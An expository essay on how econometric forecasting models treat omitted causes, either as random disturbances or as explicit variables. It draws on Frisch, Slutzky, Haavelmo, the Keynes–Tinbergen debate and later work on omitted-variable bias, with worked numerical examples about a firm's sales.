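# Omitted influences in forecasting models as random disturbances or as explicit parts of the model

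## What the error term in a forecasting model stands for

A forecasting model is an equation, or a set of equations, for computing the future value of some quantity. Economists use such models to forecast output and inflation, and electricity companies use them to forecast next week's demand. No such model includes every cause of the outcome. National output next quarter will depend on interest rates and this quarter's output, but also on harvests, strikes, elections and the spending of several million households, most of which the forecaster has no data on and does not want to model. The equation therefore includes an extra term, called the disturbance or error term, for the part of the outcome that the other terms do not explain. Forecasters usually treat this term as a random number added to the outcome each period.

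Whether a forecaster can treat the error term as random draws from a probability distribution that stays the same over time depends on which omitted influences it contains. An omitted influence is a cause of the outcome that has no variable of its own in the model. Thousands of small omitted influences may together behave like such random draws. But an omitted influence can also be systematic. It can rise and fall with a variable that the model includes, or settle at a new level after decades at the old one, and then random draws are a bad description of it. Most of the theory on when omitted influences can be treated as random comes from econometrics, the branch of economics that fits models to data, where the argument goes back to the 1920s.

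### A small model

One equation is enough to show what is at stake:

y(t) = 0.5·y(t−1) + z(t) + e(t)

Let y(t) be a firm's sales in month t, in thousands of units. Sales are the sum of half of last month's sales, export orders z, and a random term e. Export orders vary independently from month to month, with a mean of 2 and a variance of 1 (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean). The random term has mean 0 and variance 1, and it varies independently of z and of its own past. Sales vary around 4, because half of 4 plus average orders of 2 is 4.

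Sales are the endogenous variable here, meaning that the model determines them. Export orders are an exogenous variable, meaning that the modeller takes them as given. These labels depend on the model. An economist who also modelled the foreign customers' business would make export orders endogenous. The equation is a structural model if its author means it to describe a causal mechanism. On that reading, a one-off increase of 1 in export orders raises sales by 1 this month, 0.5 next month and 0.25 the month after. Someone who reads the equation only as a summary of past correlations can forecast with it, but cannot use it to claim what would happen if the firm acted to win more orders.

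Now leave z out. A forecaster who simply deletes it and forecasts 0.5·y(t−1) will come in too low by 2 in the average month. That average error, outcome minus forecast, is the forecast bias. The errors also scatter around their average, because z and e both vary, and this spread is the forecast variance: 1 + 1 = 2. A common overall score, the mean squared error, adds the square of the bias to the variance and comes to 6. Few forecasters would go on like this for long, since an average error of 2 soon shows in the record and the cure is to add a constant:

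y(t) = 2 + 0.5·y(t−1) + u(t), where u(t) = z(t) − 2 + e(t)

The constant absorbs the mean of z, and the new disturbance u contains the rest. This removes the bias, but the variance is still 2. In this example u is a random draw from an unchanging distribution, and the forecaster loses only the chance to use z. This result assumes that export orders are unrelated to last month's sales and that the mean of export orders stays at 2.

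### Mistakes in the data and causes left out

Qin and Gilbert (2001), in *The Error Term in the History of Time Series Econometrics*, trace many of the field's methodological confusions to ambivalence about what the error term is. At different times it has stood for measurement errors, the sum of the omitted causes, the shocks that drive the system, and chance that no model could remove. The algebra looks similar in each case, but the forecasts may differ.

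Measurement error preoccupied economists between the wars. If the records of both price and quantity contain mistakes, an economist fitting a line through them cannot take for granted which variable to predict from which. Gilbert and Qin (2005), in *The First Fifty Years of Modern Econometrics*, list several remedies, one of them by the Norwegian economist Ragnar Frisch. A recording mistake does not change the thing recorded, so it should not affect later forecasts. Suppose that half of any real surprise in sales carries over to the next month, and that recorded March sales are 1 higher than forecast. If the extra sales were real, the forecaster should raise the April forecast by 0.5. If a clerk miscounted, the forecast should stay the same. Most data contain some of each, so the best revision lies between 0 and 0.5. As Griliches (1974) summarises him, Frisch held that economic data contain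 both measurement errors and random disturbances, and that the relations worth finding hold only between the systematic parts.

Even with perfect records, the equation would not fit exactly, because it leaves out some influences. Economists called this second kind of error "errors in equations", and in the small model it is the z − 2 inside u. Gilbert and Qin describe a dispute in the late 1920s over why fitted demand curves so often looked wrong. E.J. Working blamed a lack of information. Mordecai Ezekiel replied that an equation with only price and quantity was a fragment of the correct model, which should include other economic factors. Economists could also remove an omitted influence from the data beforehand instead of giving it a variable. In 1914, R.A. Lehfeldt estimated the demand for wheat using quantities scaled by population, so that population growth would not disturb the result.

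All this assumes that an economist can tell a systematic cause from an accidental one. Warren Persons, who built business barometers in the United States during and after the First World War, sorted the forces behind economic data into long-term, seasonal, cyclical and accidental. He could filter out the first two, but he found the cyclical and accidental forces very hard to separate and ended up working with the two combined.

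### Shocks that keep a system moving

On a third reading, the disturbance is what makes the economy move at all. The Soviet statistician Eugen Slutzky (now spelled Slutsky) gave the classic demonstration, first in Russian in 1927 and then in English. In *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, Slutzky (1937) took the last digits of the numbers drawn in a government lottery loan and added them up ten at a time, moving along one digit for each new sum. The digits were unrelated, but neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, so the correlation between them is 0.9. It falls by 0.1 with each further step and reaches zero for sums ten places apart. The resulting series rises and falls in waves. As a natural example of such a sum, Slutzky gave the size of a crop, which depends on many days' rainfall.

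Slutzky printed part of his moving sum of random numbers beside an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877, and the two look much alike. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Meaning of Slutsky* calls such patterns indistinguishable from business cycles. The chart is weaker evidence than that, since it shows 126 terms out of more than a thousand, and a long enough random series will contain a stretch that resembles almost anything. It shows that unconnected causes can produce cycles, but not that they did so in Victorian England. It is also unclear whether the moving sum represents the way chance events accumulate in an economy or the way statisticians smooth a series. Barnett (2006), in *Chancing an interpretation*, distinguishes a "real" from a "statistical" interpretation of Slutzky's hypotheses.

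Frisch supplied the mechanism that the lottery digits lacked. His equations for an economy produced swings that died away, whereas observed cycles keep going. Frisch (1933), in *Propagation Problems and Impulse Problems in Dynamic Economics*, therefore separated the question of how a system responds to shocks from the question of where the shocks come from. He pictured a pendulum slowed by friction and struck at intervals by blows of varying strength. Its position at any moment is a weighted sum of all the past blows, and the weights trace the path it would follow after a single blow. He credited the idea to Knut Wicksell, who had remarked that a rocking-horse struck with a club moves differently from the club.

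The small model has the same form. If we repeatedly substitute the equation for the previous month's sales, this month's sales equal this month's z + e, plus half of last month's z + e, plus a quarter of the z + e from the month before that, and so on. These weights only shrink, while the pendulum's weights swing between positive and negative. If z stays at 2 and e at 0, sales settle at 4 and stay there.

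Frisch believed that random shocks supplied only part of the energy that keeps business cycles going. Following Joseph Schumpeter, he added innovations as a second source. They accumulate more or less steadily but come into large-scale use only in certain phases of the cycle. He represented them separately, with a pendulum that has water running down it and a valve whose opening depends on the pendulum's motion. The paper that did most to establish random shocks in economics therefore also includes an influence that Frisch thought was too regular to treat as random.

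Frisch also wanted to divide the error term into "stimuli", which act like shocks, and "aberrations", which are only a nuisance. According to Qin and Gilbert, he never found a statistical framework for doing this. In the 1940s, Trygve Haavelmo and the Cowles Commission, an American research group, instead made errors in equations the statistical foundation of the whole model, provided that the errors followed distributional assumptions set in advance. Interest in shocks themselves faded for a generation.

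*Observing Shocks*, by Duarte and Hoover, measures the share of articles in economics journals that use the word "shock". The share stayed between 2.5 and 5 per cent until the 1960s, began to climb steeply in 1973 and passed 23 per cent in the first decade of this century; among articles on macroeconomics it passed 44 per cent. Duarte and Hoover attribute the rise to the theory of rational expectations, which holds that people inside a model forecast as well as the model allows, so that only random surprises can make their forecasts wrong. In 1980, Christopher Sims built models in which the residuals (the part of the data left over after fitting) were the only source of movement. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott used one residual, the part of output that a production function does not attribute to labour and capital, as their measure of technology shocks. Prescott conceded that it might measure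 technology badly, and it had a pattern over time that pure noise would not have. Economists can interpret the same number as an unexplained remainder or as an observed cause.

### Chance that no model removes

Even a model that contained every cause might still have some randomness. Slutzky pointed to physics and biology, where the second law of thermodynamics and Mendel's laws rest on chance. Economics has no equally clear example. The lottery digits Slutzky used had physical causes, but they counted as random because nobody could use those causes to predict the next digit.

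A forecaster usually cannot tell from a record of sales and export orders whether the remaining e, with its variance of 1, is chance or a second omitted cause that nobody has thought of yet. In 1936 the statistician Abraham Wald distinguished two ways to define the erratic part of a series. An economist can define it internally, as whatever remains after a stated calculation on the data, or externally, by the causes that produce it. The internal definition always yields an answer, but it leaves the causes unknown. Calling a disturbance irreducible is therefore most often a decision to stop looking for causes, which may be a good decision if years of looking have turned up nothing.

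### A wider interval or a different forecast

If sales last month were 6, a forecaster who treats export orders (z) as part of the disturbance predicts 2 + 3 = 5. If z and e are both normally distributed, the interval that should contain the outcome 95 per cent of the time runs from 2.2 to 7.8. A colleague who has seen the order book and knows that export orders will be 4 predicts 3 + 4 = 7, with an interval from 5.0 to 9.0. If the book had shown orders of 1, she would have predicted 4, with an interval from 2.0 to 6.0. Compared with treating z as random, modelling it narrows the interval and moves its centre to reflect the actual orders.

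The first forecaster has made no mistake, since 95 per cent of outcomes will fall inside his intervals over many months. But his misses are concentrated in certain months. When export orders reach 4, sales exceed his upper limit about 22 per cent of the time, and those are the months in which the firm runs out of stock. His colleague's advantage comes from the order book, not the equation. Without the order book, her best guess for z would be its mean of 2, because past orders don't help predict future ones, and her forecast would be 5, like his, with the same wide interval. If average orders dropped permanently, which forecasters call a mean shift, his constant would be wrong every month, and his interval, based on the old months, would not allow for the change.

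Economists who would leave z in the disturbance point out that every model omits nearly everything. They consider this acceptable as long as the combined effect of the omitted causes keeps the same distribution and stays unrelated to the variables in the model. Under those conditions, a constant and an interval wide enough to reflect the variation describe the omitted causes correctly, and each further variable is one more thing to measure and forecast. Economists who would model z answer that the causes with the largest effects often break these conditions. A new policy or technology changes for specific reasons, and past errors are a poor guide to what happens when it does. These economists therefore prefer a rough account of such a cause inside the model to a precise estimate of the size of past forecast errors.

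## When omitted causes behave like random draws

Much of the case for leaving causes in the disturbance goes back to Haavelmo's *The Probability Approach in Econometrics* (1944). Haavelmo addressed the complaint that decisions to consume or invest depend on far more causes than anyone can measure. He accepted that an unlimited number of causes might affect an economic variable, but he thought a few might account for most of its observed movements and that economists could describe the rest with a probability distribution.

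### Potential and factual influence

Haavelmo separated two meanings of the word "influence". Let an outcome y be a function f of the causes x1, x2 and so on up to xn. The potential influence of one cause, xi, is the change in y when xi rises by some amount Δxi and every other cause stays where it is:

potential influence of xi = f(x1, …, xi + Δxi, …, xn) − f(x1, …, xi, …, xn)

To compare causes measured in different units, an economist has to choose increases that count as equally large, such as a 1 per cent increase in each. The potential influence of xi does not depend on how much xi has varied in any data set.

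Haavelmo's measure of the factual influence of xi starts by replacing xi with the same constant c in all N observations, leaving the other causes at their recorded values, and recalculating y each time. Q is the sum of the squared differences between the recalculated and original values of y, with c chosen to make this sum as small as possible. Factual influence is a constant times the square root of Q. If f is linear and that constant is 1/√N, factual influence is the size of the coefficient on xi times the standard deviation of xi in the data.

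In the small model of a firm's monthly sales, export orders z have a coefficient of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, so their potential influence (for an increase of 1) and their factual influence are both 1. Now suppose the firm ships through a single port, and closing the port would cut monthly sales by 3. If the port stayed open in all 60 months on record, its potential influence is 3 and its factual influence is zero.

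Haavelmo held that economists can leave out causes whose combined factual influence is very small compared with that of the included ones. He described two ways this can happen. The omitted causes may vary a good deal but have little potential influence, like the weather in the towns where the firm's customers live. Or they may have considerable potential influence but change very little or very seldom, like the state of the port.

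Omitting the weather and the port from the model does no harm in the 60 months on record, and omitting the weather will remain harmless. But if the port closes, sales will fall short of the forecast by an average of 3 a month during the closure. For a forecaster who has no order book and whose 95 per cent interval extends 2.8 either side of the forecast, sales will then be below the lower limit in about 56 per cent of months instead of 2.5 per cent.

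Boumans (2004), in *Measuring Instruments in Economics*, writes the effect of a disturbing factor as how strongly the outcome responds to the factor, multiplied by how much the factor has moved. Economists who can only observe, and not experiment, may find that this product is close to zero without knowing which of the two terms is small. A factor that has had little effect may later become active because of a change elsewhere in the economy. Hoover and Juselius (2012), in *Experiments, Passive Observation and Scenario Analysis*, add that a constant cause is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what would happen if it changed, though not for someone simulating what happened while it was constant. Boumans (2014), in *Haavelmo's epistemology for an inexact science*, concludes that potential influence is what matters when economists decide whether an equation represents a law, but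 that they can hardly learn about a factor's potential influence before it has had an effect.

Haavelmo also described a situation in which leaving causes out would fail. Suppose that a great many omitted causes could each have a considerable influence, and that each usually varies very little but occasionally changes a lot. Any one of them looks safe to ignore, but there are so many that at least one is nearly always changing. If there are 100 such causes, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of a large change in any month, at least one large change will occur in 87 per cent of months. If each change moves sales up or down by 3 and lasts one month, the combined effect has a standard deviation of 4.2, compared with 1 for export orders. A forecaster could still state a correct interval, but it would be too wide to be of much use. If the changes are permanent, the disturbance drifts away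 from its old level and its distribution changes over time.

Haavelmo thought experience suggested the opposite. When economists try to list the important factors in advance, he wrote, they soon run out of ideas, and many of the factors they do list turn out to have practically no factual influence. But this is evidence only about the periods economists had studied, and a strong cause that happened not to change in those periods would also have shown no factual influence. Haavelmo himself warned that economists who simplify on these grounds may discard what they need to explain a later break. He discussed this under the heading of autonomy, his word for how far a relation keeps holding when other parts of the system change.

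### Probability as a working assumption

In the 1940s many economists thought that probability applied only to things like lottery draws, where each draw is independent of the last and comes from the same population. Monthly sales are not independent in the small model, where sales in neighbouring months have a correlation of 0.5. Haavelmo replied that observations do not have to be independent for probability to apply. An economist can treat a record of 60 months as a single draw of 60 variables from a joint probability distribution, which describes how the months depend on each other.

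A joint distribution this general is hard to estimate. Juselius (2012), in *Haavelmo's Probability Approach and the Cointegrated VAR*, points out that it has many more unknown parameters than there are observations, unless the economist makes a simplifying assumption, such as roughly constant covariances over time. For 60 months of a single variable, a joint normal distribution has 60 means and 1,830 variances and covariances. The small model without z has three parameters: the constant of 2, the coefficient of 0.5 and the disturbance variance of 2. Economists can estimate these from one history only because they assume that the parameters are the same in every month.

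Haavelmo regarded probabilities as a tool, without claiming that they exist in the economy. He asked whether people who proceed as if they existed can make statements that are "correct for practical purposes". Mason, in *The Wit and Wisdom of Trygve Haavelmo*, takes the same view of the "data-generating process", the econometricians' name for the probability mechanism behind a set of data. He thinks it is useful to work as if such a mechanism existed, but dangerous to believe that it does. On this view, an omitted influence can count as random in a model even if it has definite causes, as Slutzky's lottery digits did.

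Haavelmo's main example was the consumption of one good by a group of families. Price, income and age explain some of the differences in how much they buy. Two families with the same income and age who face the same price will still buy different amounts, and an economist soon runs out of further factors that apply to every family. The remaining variation depends on many things that differ between families and, within a family, from year to year. Haavelmo gave this variation a probability distribution for each combination of the included factors. He considered the distribution as much a part of the theory as the effect of price.

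### Adding up many small causes

Haavelmo then considered the whole market, whose disturbance is the sum of the families' separate remainders. He expected this sum to be approximately normal because of the central limit theorem. Under this theorem, the sum of many independent random quantities, none of which is large compared with the total, has a nearly normal distribution, almost regardless of how the separate quantities are distributed.

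Suppose that 100 small, independent causes each push the firm's sales up or down by 0.1 with equal probability. Each has a standard deviation of 0.1, and so a variance of 0.01. Because the causes are independent, their variances add up, and the sum has a variance of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The sum would reach 10 if all the causes pushed upwards at once, but it lies between −2 and 2 about 96 per cent of the time, much as a normal variable would. The random term e in the small model could consist of these 100 causes, and the forecaster would not need to know what any of them were.

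This calculation depends heavily on independence. If every pair of the 100 causes has a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the sum becomes

100 × 0.01 × (1 + 99 × 0.1) = 10.9

and the standard deviation rises from 1 to about 3.3. A correlation of 0.1 is hard to notice between any two causes, but there are 4,950 pairs. Such a pattern arises if all 100 causes respond slightly to a common one, such as the interest rate. The common cause then accounts for 92 per cent of the variance of the sum. The disturbance takes roughly the shape of that one cause's distribution, whether normal or not, and the central limit theorem no longer helps.

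Even a tiny correlation between households' unexplained spending matters in a whole market. Suppose a million households spend an average of £50 a month each on some good, and the part of each household's spending that the model doesn't explain has a standard deviation of £10. If these parts are independent, total spending of £50 million has a standard deviation of £10,000, or 0.02 per cent. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.01, the standard deviation is about £1 million, or 2 per cent. Forecasts of national consumption have errors far larger than 0.02 per cent, so most of the disturbance must come from something other than independent differences between households, most likely causes that many households share.

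The residuals of fitted models are also evidence against a simple sum of small independent causes. Juselius writes that when economists fit a vector autoregression, which explains several variables by the past values of all of them, tests on the residuals usually reject a normal distribution, constant variance and even independence over time. She attributes this mostly to extraordinary events, such as political reforms and interventions. Economists can add a variable that marks such an event after it has happened, but this does not help them forecast the next one. In her view, ordinary events are numerous and often minor enough to treat as random, while extraordinary ones are seldom random because they follow from institutional changes that the model omits. The central limit argument therefore applies best to what remains after economists have identified the large events.

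### Why incomplete information need not bias a forecast

A forecast can be right on average even when it omits a large cause. Hendry (2017) gives a short proof in *Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics*. Let I be all the information from last period that helps predict the outcome y, and let J be the part the forecaster has.

1. Write y = f(I) + ν, where f(I) is the average outcome given all the information and ν is a surprise with a mean of zero whatever I contains.
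2. If nobody can predict ν from all of I, nobody can predict it from a part of I. The mean of ν given J is therefore also zero.
3. It follows that the mean of y given J equals the mean of f(I) given J. Call this g(J), and use it as the forecast.
4. The forecast error is y − g(J). Given J, both y and the forecast have a mean of g(J), so the error has a mean of zero and the forecast is unbiased.
5. The error also equals ν + [f(I) − g(J)]. Because ν is uncorrelated with anything that I determines, the variance of the error is the variance of ν plus the variance of f(I) − g(J). The second part is the loss from missing information.

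In the small model, J is last month's sales, and I is last month's sales plus the order book. The forecasts f(I) and g(J) differ by z(t) − 2, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Leaving out export orders therefore raises the variance of the one-month forecast error from 1 to 2 and adds no bias.

A dice experiment by Haavelmo shows how forecasts become less precise as the forecaster knows less. A player throws a black, a red and a white die, which total X. The player leaves the black die on the table and throws the other two again, making the new total Y. Finally, the player throws only the white die again, making the total Z. Someone who knows only X should forecast Z as 7 + X/3. Someone who knows Y should forecast 3.5 + 2Y/3, and someone who sees the black and red dice before the last throw should forecast 3.5 plus their sum. All three forecasts are right on average, but the variance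 of the error is 7.8 for the person who knows only X, 4.9 for the person who knows Y and 2.9 for the person who sees the two dice.

Haavelmo devised the experiment to show that what counts as a disturbance depends on the equation. The second throw of the red die is a disturbance in the relation between X and Y, but it is a systematic cause of Z, because the red die stays on the table for the last throw. In his economic parallel, an equation may leave part of a year's investment unexplained, but that part still affects profits like any other investment.

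### What the data can test

Between them, these arguments use four conditions:

- There are many omitted causes, and none of them dominates.
- The omitted causes depend on one another only weakly, if at all.
- They are unrelated to the included variables.
- Their joint distribution does not change.

Having many weakly dependent causes matters for the normal shape of the disturbance, and so for the interval around a forecast, but Hendry's proof does not require it. The forecaster could replace export orders with their average of 2 and keep the coefficient of 0.5 because export orders were not linked to the included variables. If export orders had depended on last month's sales, g(J) would still have given unbiased forecasts, but the coefficient would have been different and would no longer have measured the effect of last month's sales alone. Spanos (2006) warns that if the true equation contains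 a factor w with coefficient γ, the disturbance in an equation without w has a mean of γw instead of zero, and conclusions about the included variables may be unreliable.

Forecasters can test some of this by comparing the distribution of their residuals with a normal curve and checking whether one month's residual helps to predict the next. They cannot see how far the omitted causes depend on one another within a month, because a single series records only their sum. Data on individual households or firms would help. Links between the omitted causes and the included variables are harder to detect. Least squares, the usual way of fitting an equation, makes the residuals uncorrelated with every included variable in the sample, even if the omitted causes are strongly correlated with those variables. An economist who suspects such a link needs data on the omitted cause, or an experiment.

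Economists also have many tests of whether a model's coefficients stayed the same over the sample. Juselius notes that the result often depends crucially on whether the economist has first allowed for the major known reforms and changes of regime. A model that passes has therefore often already been corrected with hindsight. A forecaster can learn even less from individual errors. Hendry distinguishes between extreme draws from a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are more common than under the normal curve, and draws made after the distribution itself has shifted. A single very large error could be either. Several in a row with the same sign are highly unlikely if the draws are independent, but the forecaster can see that pattern only after making the errors.

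No test covers future months. Hendry's proof requires that the distributions stay constant, and Haavelmo's chapter on prediction assumes that the distribution of past observations fully determines that of future ones. Haavelmo called this a certain persistence in the mechanism that produces the data. He didn't prove it, but pointed to the long record of people who had done well by expecting past patterns to continue. The firm's sales figures can't show whether its sales patterns would continue if the port closed, because the port was open in all 60 months.

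## Omitted causes that are tied to the included ones

In 1939 and 1940, John Maynard Keynes and the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen argued over whether economists can leave some causes out of a model and still measure the effects of the others. The League of Nations had asked Tinbergen to test theories of the business cycle against data. He used multiple regression, which estimates a coefficient for each of several explanatory variables in an equation. In one equation, he explained investment by profits, interest rates, the price of capital goods and three other variables.

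### Keynes's complete list

Keynes (1939) reviewed the first volume of this work in *Official Papers* and asked whether the method needed a complete list of the significant causes. He argued that if an economist includes three genuine causes but omits a significant fourth, the method cannot find the relative importance of the three. The causes would also have to be measurable, which Keynes thought ruled out any problem in which government policy, inventions or expectations matter, and the business cycle in particular.

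In *On a Method of Statistical Business-Cycle Research. A Reply*, Tinbergen (1940) agreed that the list of causes had to include the relevant ones. He thought that leaving out the others did no harm if they behaved like random residuals and were not systematically correlated with the included variables. Economists who did not know beforehand which causes were relevant would have to try them out. In *On a Method of Statistical Business-Cycle Research. A Comment*, Keynes (1940) doubted that different economists would end up with the same equation. He asked whether seventy economists with the same statistics would agree as the seventy translators of the Hebrew Bible did in the legend, where they worked in separate rooms and produced identical texts.

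Tinbergen's requirement is less demanding than a complete list of causes, and it is enough for measuring the effects of the included ones. But his proposed check, testing the residuals for serial correlation (correlation between one period's residual and the next), was inadequate. It shows whether the omitted causes persist over time, but not whether they are tied to the included ones, which least-squares residuals cannot show directly. Tinbergen also used Frisch's "bunch maps", diagrams of how the estimated coefficients change as the economist adds variables, but these require data on the added variables.

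Tinbergen replied that the residuals in his equations left room for causes that nobody can measure. His equation for residential building in Stockholm had its largest negative residual in 1933, when there was a strike. Keynes pointed out that a larger residual would then sometimes be a sign of a better analysis, although Tinbergen generally judged his equations by how small the residuals were. A strike is a favourable case for Tinbergen because it is brief and its date is known. He also assigned outside events that change expectations to the residuals, because he thought they were usually unsystematic. That is harder to accept in an equation that includes profits, since news that makes firms optimistic may well raise both profits and investment.

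Keynes's other main doubt was whether the relations stay the same over time. He thought the most important condition for forecasting was that everything outside the included variables should be uniform, and he suggested splitting the data into sub-periods to see whether the coefficients agreed. In a letter to the League, which Pinzón-Fuchs quotes in *Reconciling Keynes and Tinbergen?*, he wrote that he saw no reason why the coefficients should not differ every year. Tinbergen answered that he had compared sub-periods in some cases. He also thought that economists could often tell which relation a change would affect. For example, a new tariff changes the supply of certain imports but leaves the demand function unchanged.

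Many economists later dismissed Keynes's review as the grumbling of an older man who did not understand the new methods. In 1985 Hashem Pesaran and Ron Smith compared the debate to historians refighting Waterloo, with Keynes, like Napoleon, losing every time whatever the merits of his campaign. Pinzón-Fuchs finds more of Keynes's thinking in later practice than this dismissal suggests. In 1944 the Cowles Commission recruited Lawrence Klein, an expert on Keynes's theory, to rebuild Tinbergen's model of the American economy. Klein held that such a model was valid only for a limited time and place, and that economists should keep revising and re-estimating it. Re-estimating a model helps when its coefficients drift, but does not by itself add a cause that the model omits.

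### How an omitted cause changes a coefficient

Suppose a firm sells its product through shops. Let y be its sales in a month, x its spending on advertising and z the number of shops that stock the product, all in convenient units and as deviations from their averages. Sales depend on both causes and on a random term e:

y = x + z + e

More shops stock the product in months when the firm advertises more:

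z = 0.5x + v

Here v is the part of z that is unrelated to advertising. Assume that x, v and e are independent of each other and each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An economist who has no data on shops can only fit sales to advertising. Substituting the second equation into the first shows what he will find:

y = x + (0.5x + v) + e = 1.5x + (v + e)

Because v + e is unrelated to x, the estimated slope will be close to 1.5 in a large sample, although the coefficient on x in the first equation is 1. For any coefficients β, γ and δ, the same steps give:

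1. y = βx + γz + e
2. z = δx + v, where δ is the covariance of x and z divided by the variance of x
3. slope on x alone = β + γδ

The extra term γδ is the omitted-variable bias. It is zero if z has no effect on sales (γ = 0) or no link with advertising (δ = 0). Keynes was therefore wrong that any significant missing cause biases the other coefficients. If the number of shops varied independently of advertising, the economist would find the right slope of 1 without any data on shops. The bias can also be negative. If fewer shops stocked the product when the firm advertised more, with δ = −1, the slope would be zero and advertising would appear to have no effect.

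For forecasting, the slope of 1.5 is better than the "true" coefficient of 1. When x is 2, the number of shops is on average 1 above normal, so sales are on average 3 above normal. A slope of 1.5 gives a forecast of 3, while a slope of 1 gives 2. Over all months, the error variance is 2 with a slope of 1.5 and 2.25 with a slope of 1. Advertising helps forecast sales partly because it indicates how many shops stock the product, and the larger slope uses that information. A forecaster who also had data on shops could include both variables, each with a coefficient of 1, and reduce the error variance to 1.

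This works only while the link between advertising and shops lasts. If shops stop responding, so that z = v, average sales at x = 2 fall to 2 above normal, but the forecast remains 3. In months with unusually little advertising, the forecast will be too low. The errors may still average zero over the year, so a forecaster who checks only the average error will miss the problem.

Whether the extra 0.5 is a bias depends on why advertising and shops move together. *Let's Take the Bias Out of Econometrics* (Qin, 2016) distinguishes two cases with the same algebra, confounding and mediation. The firm may advertise more before Christmas, when shops widen their range anyway. This is confounding, and 1.5 overstates the effect of advertising. If instead shopkeepers see the advertisements and order the product, this is mediation. Advertising then has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of 0.5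 through the shops, so 1.5 is its total effect. The forecast is the same in both cases, but a manager setting the advertising budget would need to know which one applies.

An omitted cause can also become tied to an included variable through feedback. Keynes pointed out that profits depend on investment as well as the other way round. Suppose that

investment = 0.5 × profits + u
profits = 0.5 × investment + w

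where u and w are independent and have the same variance. Anything in u that raises investment also raises profits, so the disturbance in the first equation is correlated with profits. A regression of investment on profits then gives a slope of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Tinbergen thought that a statistician could estimate both relations, and state the uncertainty in the ordinary way, if economists could say which variables belonged in each. But ordinary least squares gives 0.8 here however much data there is, and the usual margin of error would shrink around the wrong number. Haavelmo demonstrated this problem in 1943. Qin doubts that the standard correction has done much good in practice. It replaces profits by a prediction of profits from outside variables, and she argues that in macroeconomic work the uncorrected estimates have almost always performed better.

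### Which variable did the model omit?

The bias formula assumes that the economist can say what the omitted variable is. John Pratt and Robert Schlaifer objected in the 1980s that there is no single answer. In the example, define a new variable s = z − 0.5x, the number of shops beyond what the level of advertising would lead one to expect. Since z = s + 0.5x, the first equation becomes

y = 1.5x + s + e

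This equation gives the same sales as the original in every month, but its coefficient on advertising is 1.5 instead of 1, and its omitted variable is unrelated to advertising. Using z + x as the omitted variable would make the coefficient 0. In general, using z − kx as the omitted variable gives a coefficient of 1 + k, for any number k.

*Endogeneity, Time-Varying Coefficients, and Incorrect vs. Correct Ways of Specifying the Error Terms* (Swamy, Mehta and Chang, 2017) quotes Pratt and Schlaifer's conclusion that requiring the included variables to be independent of "the" omitted ones is "meaningless unless the definite article is deleted". The condition can hold only for certain "sufficient sets" of omitted variables, which together with the included variables determine the outcome. In the example, s (which equals v) is such a variable, and e stands for the remaining causes. Observing s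 requires knowing both z and the strength of z's link to x.

Swamy, Mehta and Chang conclude from this that no data can reveal the coefficients of an equation whose error term stands for omitted variables, which goes too far if the economist can say what should stay fixed. A coefficient of 1 is the effect of more advertising with the number of shops unchanged, and 1.5 is the effect with s unchanged, which lets the number of shops rise along with advertising. Both are definite quantities. Haavelmo's potential influence also requires someone to name the other causes that stay fixed. Biørn (2017), in *Identification, Instruments, Omitted Variables, and Rudimentary Models*, asks whether "omitted variables" has a meaning for a single equation when the economist has not fully described its surroundings. In the example, the second equation supplies that description, and without it there would be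 no reason to prefer 1 to 1.5.

A forecaster who has only x does not need to choose a value of k. The omitted variable z − kx is uncorrelated with x only when k = 0.5, and least squares finds the coefficient on x that corresponds to that value.

### Coefficients that change over time

Swamy, Mehta and Chang propose a remedy for economists who want the effect of x itself. They let every coefficient change from period to period, much as Keynes had said it might. With one included and one omitted variable, their method works as follows:

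1. Write the outcome as y(t) = a0(t) + a1(t)·x(t) + c(t)·z(t).
2. Write the omitted variable as z(t) = b0(t) + b1(t)·x(t).
3. Substitute the second equation into the first. The coefficient on x(t) becomes a1(t) + c(t)·b1(t).
4. Explain the changes in this coefficient by other observed variables, called coefficient drivers, and a random error.
5. Use the drivers to separate a1(t), the "bias-free component", from c(t)·b1(t), the omitted-variable bias.

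For the firm, a1 is 1 and c·b1 is 0.5, so step 3 is the same bias formula, except that its values can change each month. The sufficient set b0(t) becomes part of the intercept. In the full method, the coefficient also includes a bias from errors in measuring x.

Step 5 depends on strong assumptions. Given the drivers, the coefficients must be independent of the included variables, and the coefficients' random errors must have mean zero and be independent over time. The economist also has to choose some drivers closely related to the bias-free component and others closely related to the bias. For the effect of education on earnings, Swamy, Mehta and Chang recommend using age, number of children and family income as drivers, whereas a conventional regression would include them as separate causes of earnings. To divide such variables correctly between the two components, an economist must already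 know a good deal about the omitted causes.

The method would not help the firm. Its coefficient is 1.5 in every month, so there is no variation for the drivers to explain, and nothing in the data divides 1.5 into 1 and 0.5. (Forecasters also use time-varying coefficients without trying to separate the components, simply so that a model can adapt.)

### What the residuals can show

The regression of sales on advertising alone could pass every test of its residuals even though it omits a relevant cause. Spanos (2006) explains why in *Revisiting the omitted variables argument*. He calls a model statistically adequate if its assumptions about the distribution of the data are valid. A linear regression assumes that, for given values of x, the outcome is normally distributed, with a mean that is a linear function of x and a variance that does not depend on x. It also assumes that the observations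 are independent and that the parameters stay constant over time. A model can satisfy all of these assumptions without including every relevant cause. Whether it includes them is a matter of substantive adequacy, meaning how well the model describes the phenomenon it represents.

If x, v and e are normal and independent from month to month, the regression with a slope of 1.5 meets all five assumptions. A second firm, whose advertising has a direct effect of 1.5 and whose number of shops is unrelated to advertising, would have sales and advertising figures with exactly the same distribution. No test that uses only those figures could tell the two firms apart. Spanos adds that the slope of 1.5 is a good estimate of the parameter in its own equation, and is biased only as an estimate of the coefficient in the larger equation with z.

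He illustrates this with 120 simulated observations. The estimated slope on x is 0.777 without a second variable w and 0.671 with it. Both equations are statistically adequate, yet w has a clearly non-zero coefficient of −0.223. Leaving w out raises the residual standard deviation only from about 5.3 to 5.8. That increase would matter less to a forecaster than the change in slope would to someone measuring the effect of x.

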